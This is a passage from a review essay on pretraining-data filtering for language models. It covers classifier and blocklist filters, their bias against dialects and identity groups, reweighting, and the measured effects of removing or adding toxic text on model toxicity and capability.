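For its final filter, Anthropic used the fine-tuned classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. It drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of ±0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options. Anthropic describes the result as a 33% reduction, meaning a reduction in the part of the score above chance:

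(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, or 2.9 percentage points. If the margins are standard errors, the 33% is uncertain by about six points either way. Chen and colleagues measured several thresholds and seem to have picked this one after seeing the results, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is.

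Performance did not drop significantly in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge, although the mathematics results were noisy. It also held up in ordinary chemistry and biology, which is more impressive because a filter that removed too much would damage those subjects first.

The model trained on unfiltered data scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little of this knowledge for filtering to remove. A larger model might learn more from whatever harmful text the filter missed. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target, but they do not describe checking the documents they kept in the same way, so the published results don't show how much harmful text remained.

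### Likelihood, influence and intent

Before language models could reliably follow written rules, researchers found other ways to use them as filters. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing views they wanted to remove, such as racism and jingoism. They added each phrase to the opening of a document and had a language model calculate how likely it was as a continuation. For a document d and trigger phrases t, the score was:

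score(d) = the highest value of log p(t | d) over all phrases t

A racist sentence is more likely to follow a racist article than a recipe, so a high score suggests the document expresses similar views. Ngo and colleagues used a blocklist for slurs and explicit content, then removed documents that scored above a threshold. The final corpus was 3.7% smaller than the original.

Eleven of their colleagues read samples of the documents marked for removal and of those marked to keep. They judged 9.4% of the documents marked for removal harmful, compared with 0.7% of those marked to keep. Another 5.9% of the documents marked for removal discussed hateful views or argued against them, and 83% were unrelated to hateful views. If these rates hold across the whole corpus, the filter removed 3.7% of the documents but caught only about a third of the harmful ones.

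Models trained on the filtered corpus produced less toxic text, as measured by Perspective, but did slightly worse on two standard prediction tests than models trained on unfiltered text. The method needed a fairly capable scorer. Ngo and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and models with 355 million or fewer did not reliably find the right documents. The method is attractive because a developer can target a new kind of text by writing a new phrase, with no labelled examples. Ngo and colleagues point out that someone could just as easily use it to remove the views of political opponents.

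Developers can instead score documents by their influence on the model. They start with examples of bad behaviour and look for training documents that push the model towards it. Many of these methods compare gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would change if it trained on a given text. A document gets a high score if it would change the model in a similar way to a bad example.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Each method ranked the whole set, and a ranking with all the unsafe examples at the top would score 1. LESS, which compares gradients, scored between 0.63 and 0.70 depending on the model. WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe conversations, scored 0.83.

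In a second test, the harmless set included conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. LESS's scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.52, while WildGuard's stayed at 0.82. A simpler method, which compares a model's internal representations of two texts, fell from 0.99 to 0.59 on the largest model. The methods that rely on similarity often confused refusals with harmful answers because the two share much the same subject and vocabulary. A developer who filtered this way could delete the examples that teach a model to refuse.

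To avoid this kind of confusion, Mendu and colleagues distinguish pages that promote harm, which they call toxic, from pages that discuss it. Their small classifier, HarmFormer, reads up to 1,024 tokens and judges each of the five kinds of harm separately. The table gives F1 scores for recognising toxic pages.

| Kind of harm | GPT-4o with the prompt, against expert labels | HarmFormer, against the prompt's labels |
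|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any of these | 0.83 | 0.85 |

HarmFormer's scores overstate its performance because they measure agreement with GPT-4o. It scored 0.88 for self-inflicted harm by usually matching GPT-4o's labels, but GPT-4o itself scored only 0.69 against the experts' labels. The 0.69 is also uncertain because the experts' test set contained only 12 toxic pages of this kind.

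The experts' pages were also unrepresentative of the web. Mendu and colleagues ran a broad prompt over a million pages and flagged about 50,000 as possibly harmful. They picked pages from these to cover every kind of harm and added some unrelated ones. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with 2–4% of pages in web corpora. Precision could be lower on the open web, where toxic pages are rarer, although most innocent pages there would also be easier to recognise. The recall figure may be too high, because toxic pages that the broad prompt missed were unlikely to be in the test.

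Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for evaluating moderation tools. This test is a more independent check, though it uses sentences instead of web pages. HarmFormer caught 84% of the toxic texts with 64% precision, for an F1 of 0.73. GPT-4o with the prompt had an F1 of 0.80, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 0.70 at best, and Perspective had 0.66.

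## Whose writing filters remove by mistake

Precision and recall are averages over all the text a filter scores, but the filter's mistakes may fall mostly on one group of people.

These mistakes often begin with the labelled examples. Annotators who don't know a dialect may mark its ordinary phrases as rude. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also common among the examples labelled toxic, because abusive comments mention these groups unusually often. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the dialect or the words with toxicity, so it gives high scores to harmless text that contains them. A blocklist has the same effect if it includes a word that members of a group use about themselves. Deleting everything the filter flags then removes more of these groups' text than other people's.

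Suppose a group accounts for 10% of the mentions of people in a corpus, and a filter removes 30% of those mentions but only 10% of the rest. Out of every 100 mentions, 7 of the group's 10 remain, along with 81 of the other 90. The group's share is now 7/88, or about 8%. In general, if p is the original share, r is the removal rate for the group and q is the rate for everyone else:

new share = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

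The share falls whenever r is greater than q, even if the filter makes no mistakes. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted positive and negative words in C4, Google's filtered web corpus. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A perfectly accurate filter for negative sentiment would therefore probably remove a larger share of the text about Arabs than of the text about Jewish people. To find out whether a classifier is biased, researchers need to compare its mistakes on harmless text across groups.

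### Dialect and names

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured how dialect correlated with crowdworkers' labels in two collections of tweets. They identified dialect with a model built from 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data. It estimates how closely a text's vocabulary matches African American English, White-aligned English and two other varieties. The estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in a collection of about 100,000.

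Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. For the other classifier, the rates of wrongly labelling tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because the first classifier agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Presumably the annotators had labelled most of the former offensive, so a classifier that usually applied that label would usually match theirs. The 46.3% also excludes any harmless tweets that the annotators themselves had wrongly labelled offensive.

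To check their results without relying on the dialect model, Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifiers labeled tweets by African American users "offensive" 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. This is evidence of bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues assumed.

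The toxicity classifier Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two mean the same thing in African American English. At the 80% threshold that Stranisci and Hardmeier used, a filter would keep the first sentence and delete the second. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found systematic racial bias in every case.

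Sentiment classifiers can also score the same sentence differently depending on the name in it. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 8,640 short sentences in matching versions, such as "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "Amanda" instead of "Ebony". They tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a text was, 29 gave consistently lower scores to sentences with African American names, 4 gave higher scores, and 3 showed no significant difference.

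The typical gap among those 29 was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would affect only documents close to a filter's threshold. If scores were spread evenly and a filter removed everything below 0.05, lowering one group's scores by 0.01 would raise its removal rate from 5% to 6%. The cause is unclear, but the lexicons and pretrained components that many teams added may be partly responsible, because a simple classifier that Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained on the competition's tweets alone had a slight bias in the other direction.

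### The C4 word list

C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word from a list made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list contains slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex". This filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%.

Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages by dialect, using the same dialect model as Sap and colleagues. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They also grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary. Largely sexual groups contained 31% of these pages, and other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

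The blocklist was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. They recommend against using blocklists on web corpora at all.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 texts from C4 that the dialect model had assigned to that dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore covers both real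 dialect and pages that share some of its vocabulary, and the rate for real dialect could be higher or lower. Sap and colleagues' results may be less affected because the model was built for tweets.

Deas and colleagues did find other signs that filters work against the dialect. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than the dialect, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics. The C4 list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. A model trained on C4 would get less of the dialect and a less typical sample of it.

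### The effect on a whole corpus

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the share of mentions of named people that each filter would remove from samples of Common Crawl. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
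| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The harm filters usually removed a larger share of women's mentions than of men's, sometimes three or four times as large. But they removed so little overall that the balance of the corpus hardly changed. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, and the C4 word list would reduce that to 21.2%. A routine quality filter, based on similarity to OpenWebText, would raise it to 24.7% because it removes more mentions of men. In this test, the quality filter's effect on the gender balance was about ten times as large as the word list's.

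Some of the gap between women and men reflects what the pages were about. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor. Other removals look like mistakes. The five most frequent matches included "married to" for the slur list and "dick" for the word list. "Dick" is also short for Richard, and Stranisci and Hardmeier examined only sentences that named a person.

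Quality filters can also remove more pages on some topics and from some occupations than others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten quality and language filters on one page from each of 10.3 million websites that also had a page describing their owner. Gopher's rules, which cover features such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 47% of the pages from one group of fashion sites but 19% of those from legal sites. They removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Many pages in the most heavily filtered groups consisted of product names, and probably pictures, so removing them may not harm a language model much. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

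### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested four filters and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content) on sentences from Common Crawl. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mentioned.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
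|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| HateBase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

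The word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. No other filter did. HateBERT showed no such difference, but it flagged almost nothing.

The audit describes these as rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, not among all sentences in a corpus. Comparing two groups by these rates can give the opposite result from comparing them by the share of all their sentences removed. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 200 of 1,000 about another, and the word list flags 77 of the 100 and 97 of the 200. Its rates among flagged sentences are 77% and 48.5%, but it would remove 7.7% of all sentences about the first group and 9.7% of those about the second.

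The published rates don't quite fit the audit's description either. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%. The differences between groups may still be real, but the percentages may be unreliable.

The audit also reports that the word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% may mean that many of the sentences came from a few similar websites, perhaps pornographic ones. If so, the rates would be weak evidence of how the filters treat mentions of Central Americans in general.

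Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, which the students wanted to keep as health information.

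The filters' precision is probably higher than 11.5%, because the 500 sentences were chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be the hardest cases. The students agreed 85% of the time, but after correcting for chance, their agreement was a moderate 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Some of their decisions were also debatable. They kept an escort agency's advertisement that all three guardrails had flagged and many developers would delete. One student explained that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

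### Detoxified models and minority language

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for the same bias in finished models. They applied four methods of making GPT-2's output less toxic, all of which relied on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. One method continued GPT-2's training on only the non-toxic comments, which is similar to filtering the corpus. The others used the labels to steer or select the model's output.

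Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English at zero detoxification strength, and almost 400 times as high at high strength.

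Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. All four detoxification methods made the output less toxic, but the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English. Microsoft's chatbot Zo had shown a similar fault, as it could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

This is only indirect evidence about corpus filtering, because GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text. But it suggests that biased toxicity labels can make a model worse at handling a group's harmless language, and that stronger filtering with the same labels would worsen the problem.

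### Reweighting and narrower filters

Reweighting makes the text or images that remain after filtering count for more in training. OpenAI used it for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, and its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains why. OpenAI had filtered sexual and violent pictures out of hundreds of millions of captioned images with image classifiers. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, reasoning that teaching a model something later would be easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed were harmless.

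OpenAI then compared a model trained on the filtered images with one trained on the full set. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly men and the filtered model almost exclusively men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images more often showed women in sexualised contexts and that its classifiers might also be biased.

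To correct the balance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If it gave an image a probability P of being from the unfiltered set, the image's weight in training was:

weight = P / (1 − P)

An image with P = 0.8 therefore counted four times as much as one with P = 0.5. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would recognise broad kinds of image that the filters had made rarer, without learning exactly which images they removed. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values. The retrained model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. It presumably still showed mostly male chief executives, because OpenAI was correcting only the bias that filtering had added.

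Reweighting restores a group's share but not the removed material. In the invented example at the start of this section, weighting the group's surviving mentions by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, would return its share to 10%. For C4, pages in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of pages in White-aligned English. Judging by Deas and colleagues' annotations, more than half of the pages given extra weight would not contain the dialect. Deas and colleagues also found that over a quarter of the African American English in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to generate, though their annotators hardly agreed on this.

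For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI reports that this enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gives no figures. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, young and female, so the gender balance of its output depended on more than how many images of women the filters removed.

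### Better labels, context and separate thresholds

A more direct remedy is to improve the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time without further information, 33.1% when told the dialect, and 30.1% when asked to consider the author's likely race. They may have changed their answers partly to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on its mistakes is unknown.

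Classifiers that use context should help in principle, but the 2026 audit is not very encouraging. The three guardrails it tested, which are language models that process the whole sentence, flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, while Dolma's much simpler classifier flagged the two at similar rates. Some of the guardrails' extra flags may have been correct, however, and the audit does not compare mistakes on harmless sentences alone. Developers could make that comparison before using a filter. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dolma's developers are unusual in having tested their toxicity classifier on different dialects.

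Developers could also set a separate threshold for each group so that harmless text from every group is equally likely to be removed. None of these studies tests this on a training corpus. The method would not work for a blocklist, which has no score to adjust. With a classifier, developers would need to know which group each document belongs to, and the dialect model that Dodge and colleagues used is too unreliable on web pages to identify this. Sorting documents by identity terms would be easier, but a more lenient threshold for pages containing the word "gay" would also let through more abuse of gay people.

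## Effects of removing toxic text on the trained model

Developers might accept a toxicity filter's mistakes if filtering made the trained model much less abusive. To test whether it does, researchers train the same kind of model on filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus, then compare what the models write and how well they do other tasks.

### Measuring toxic output

Many of these comparisons use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 toxic and harmless sentence openings from English web pages. A model continues each opening 25 times, because its output is partly random and may be abusive only occasionally. A classifier, usually Perspective, then gives each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

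A common headline figure is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. This can be high even when toxic continuations are rare. If each continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, the share is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

With p at only 2.3%, this comes to 44%. The formula is approximate because some openings are much more provocative than others. *GAPS* (2026), which tests a way of correcting models after training, instead uses ten continuations and reports the share of all continuations that are toxic. This would give a much lower percentage for the same model.

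A more serious problem is that the same classifier often filters the corpus and scores the trained model's output. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reviews 241 papers, of which 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also used it for these purposes, according to an engineering manager at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

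If the classifier misses politely worded insults and flags harmless text because it contains the word "gay", the filter will leave the insults in the corpus and remove harmless text about gay people. A model trained on the filtered corpus will produce as many polite insults as one trained on the original, but it will mention gay people less often, so the classifier will rate its output as less toxic. Human ratings can reveal this kind of error, but they are expensive, so most studies rely on the classifier.

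According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service only until December 31, 2026. After that, researchers won't be able to repeat the older measurements exactly.

### Two early experiments

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4. Google had already removed many pages from this corpus with a word list, and the team used Perspective to remove more. The last two columns show the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

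| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Only about 0.6% of C4's documents have a Perspective score of 0.5 or more, which marks them as likely to be toxic. Even the mildest of these filters removed about 25 times that many documents.

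Because Perspective was used both to filter text and to score the models' output, Welbl and colleagues also had people rate samples of the output. The average human rating fell along with Perspective's, so the improvement was real. But Perspective became less accurate as the models became less toxic. After the strongest interventions, the raters found no toxicity in most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as likely to be toxic. Of the continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore remove more harmless text without making the model any less abusive.

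Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. The standard measure is prediction loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. With the strongest filter, the loss rose by 0.9 on the most toxic documents, so the model typically gave the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. The loss also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, and it rose more on text by and about minority groups, as expected from the biased removals. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters still found the model's writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

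Filtering the output worked better than filtering the corpus. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model generate up to four continuations of each opening, and a separate classifier selected the first one it labeled safe, or the least toxic if none qualified. With this filter, 31% of toxic openings and 5% of harmless ones led to a toxic continuation, lower than with any of the training filters. The result is also less circular, because Perspective scored the output but was not used to select it. However, an output filter only helps if people use it, and a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot ensure that they do.

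In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested thresholds closer to the recommendations in Perspective's documentation. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a version of C4 without the word-list filter. To measure how well each model recognised toxicity, they trained it further on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive stereotypes, then tested it on new examples. They also tested question answering on subjects ranging from biology to common sense. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text.

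| Threshold | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The smallest losses in recognition may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by almost two points on one recognition test. The trend is more convincing, because recognition got steadily worse as the filter became stricter, and filtering another corpus, the Pile, had a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues had already found that filtering weakened recognition. A toxicity classifier built on their most heavily filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered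 model.

Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the 8% of C4 that Perspective rated least toxic. Toxicity recognition improved by 1.4% and question answering by 1.7%, but toxic output rose by 15.6%. They suggest filtering this way when training a model for content moderation.

### Lost text or lost toxicity

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in question answering might be explained simply by a stricter toxicity filter leaving less text. Their tests of a quality filter, which keeps text resembling Wikipedia and books, suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Removing 16% of C4 with the quality filter improved question answering by 1.0%, whereas removing a similar amount of toxic text made it 1.2% worse.

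*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports contrary evidence from very small models. Removing the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the corpus, slightly reduced performance and significantly reduced social bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. In that test, the performance loss came from having less text, and the drop in bias came from having less toxicity. A developer with spare text could avoid most of the performance loss by replacing what the filter removed.

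Longpre and colleagues' quality filter also increased toxic output by 7–11%. One possible reason is that the filter favours books, which contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. That cannot be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality text instead of the lowest increased toxic output by a similar amount. A developer who filters only for quality may end up with a more abusive base model.

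### Adding toxic text on purpose

Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. tested base models for toxic output, but most people use models that have gone through post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) examines whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct afterwards.

Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models of the Olmo design on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 the same, raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice. Models with more 4chan posts therefore trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

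The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data in their training data rose to 20%. They also became better at recognising toxicity, while their general knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, models given equal amounts of training scored 31.2% without 4chan data and 32.1% with 10% 4chan data.

Li and colleagues then corrected the models, mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers correspond to properties such as toxicity. A simple classifier trained to tell toxic text from harmless text can find such a direction, and steering pushes the model's activity in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads, which are small components that combine information from different words.

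They also tried DPO, a common form of post-training that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxigen is a set of prompts about minority groups. Perspective's toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Correction | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
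| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

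At every steering strength, the model that had seen 4chan was less toxic than the clean one, but the same setting also disrupted it more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, so it is fairer to compare the two at similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With weak steering, it did at least as well on both tests as the clean model with medium steering, and its loss was lower. The advantage is therefore large on Toxigen and small or absent on RealToxicityPrompts, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues also used Toxigen to train classifiers on the models' internal activity.

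The DPO results are stronger evidence because the losses are almost equal. DPO hardly changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but reduced the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 13.0. Instructing the models to be respectful also worked better on the 4chan model, which scored 24.8 against the clean model's 31.0. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, gave a benefit of only about two points on each test.

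Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment.

Without steering, an automated attack that tries to make a model produce harmful answers succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference between the two models could be chance.

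### Why toxicity might be easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in. The directions for different properties therefore overlap. They define the entanglement of property i as its largest overlap with any other property:

entanglement of i = the highest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

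Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the value is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it points the same way as one of them or exactly the opposite way. If the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. This would probably make its writing about medicine worse.

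A model trained on little toxic text may have no clear direction for it. Li and colleagues tested this idea by training a tiny model with four internal dimensions on twelve artificial patterns. When some patterns were rare in the training data, their directions were more entangled than the others. As these patterns became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average.

They then looked for a similar effect in the 1-billion-parameter models by training a classifier on the activity of each attention head. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, and steering uses only the best heads.

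This supports the idea that toxic training text makes toxicity easier to detect inside a model. It is weaker evidence that the toxicity direction overlaps less with everything else. If it did, steering should damage the 4chan model less, but at the same setting it did more damage. The same setting may not steer both models equally strongly, however. The explanation also doesn't account for the worse results above 10%.

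The whole effect could also come from the informal conversation in 4chan posts rather than the abuse, since C4 may contain too little of either. Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus an equal amount of polite forum posts, which would have separated the two explanations.

### Quality filters with unlimited computing power

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue against filtering more generally in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They tested language and quality filters, none of which targets toxicity. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. One filter kept only English, another removed repetitive pages, and a third required common words such as "the". The other two, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, each combine several filters. The loosest filter kept 50% of the tokens and the strictest kept 2%.

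Mohri and colleagues then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. Filtering helped when the models were small or the training was short. But with long enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Results on three simple benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

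One likely reason is that the filtered versions run out of new information. A filter that keeps 2% of the sample leaves only 14 million tokens, and a model may still learn something from a poor web page. Having so few tokens is not the full explanation, because the unfiltered sample still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues increased the most strictly filtered version to 100 million tokens. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, presumably because related words still appeared together.

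Larger corpora need much more training before the unfiltered version outperforms the filtered one. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered version overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover for a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they give for the largest training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

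The projection extends the trend to a corpus 24,000 times larger than any they tested. It also implies an enormous model. The usual estimate of training computation is:

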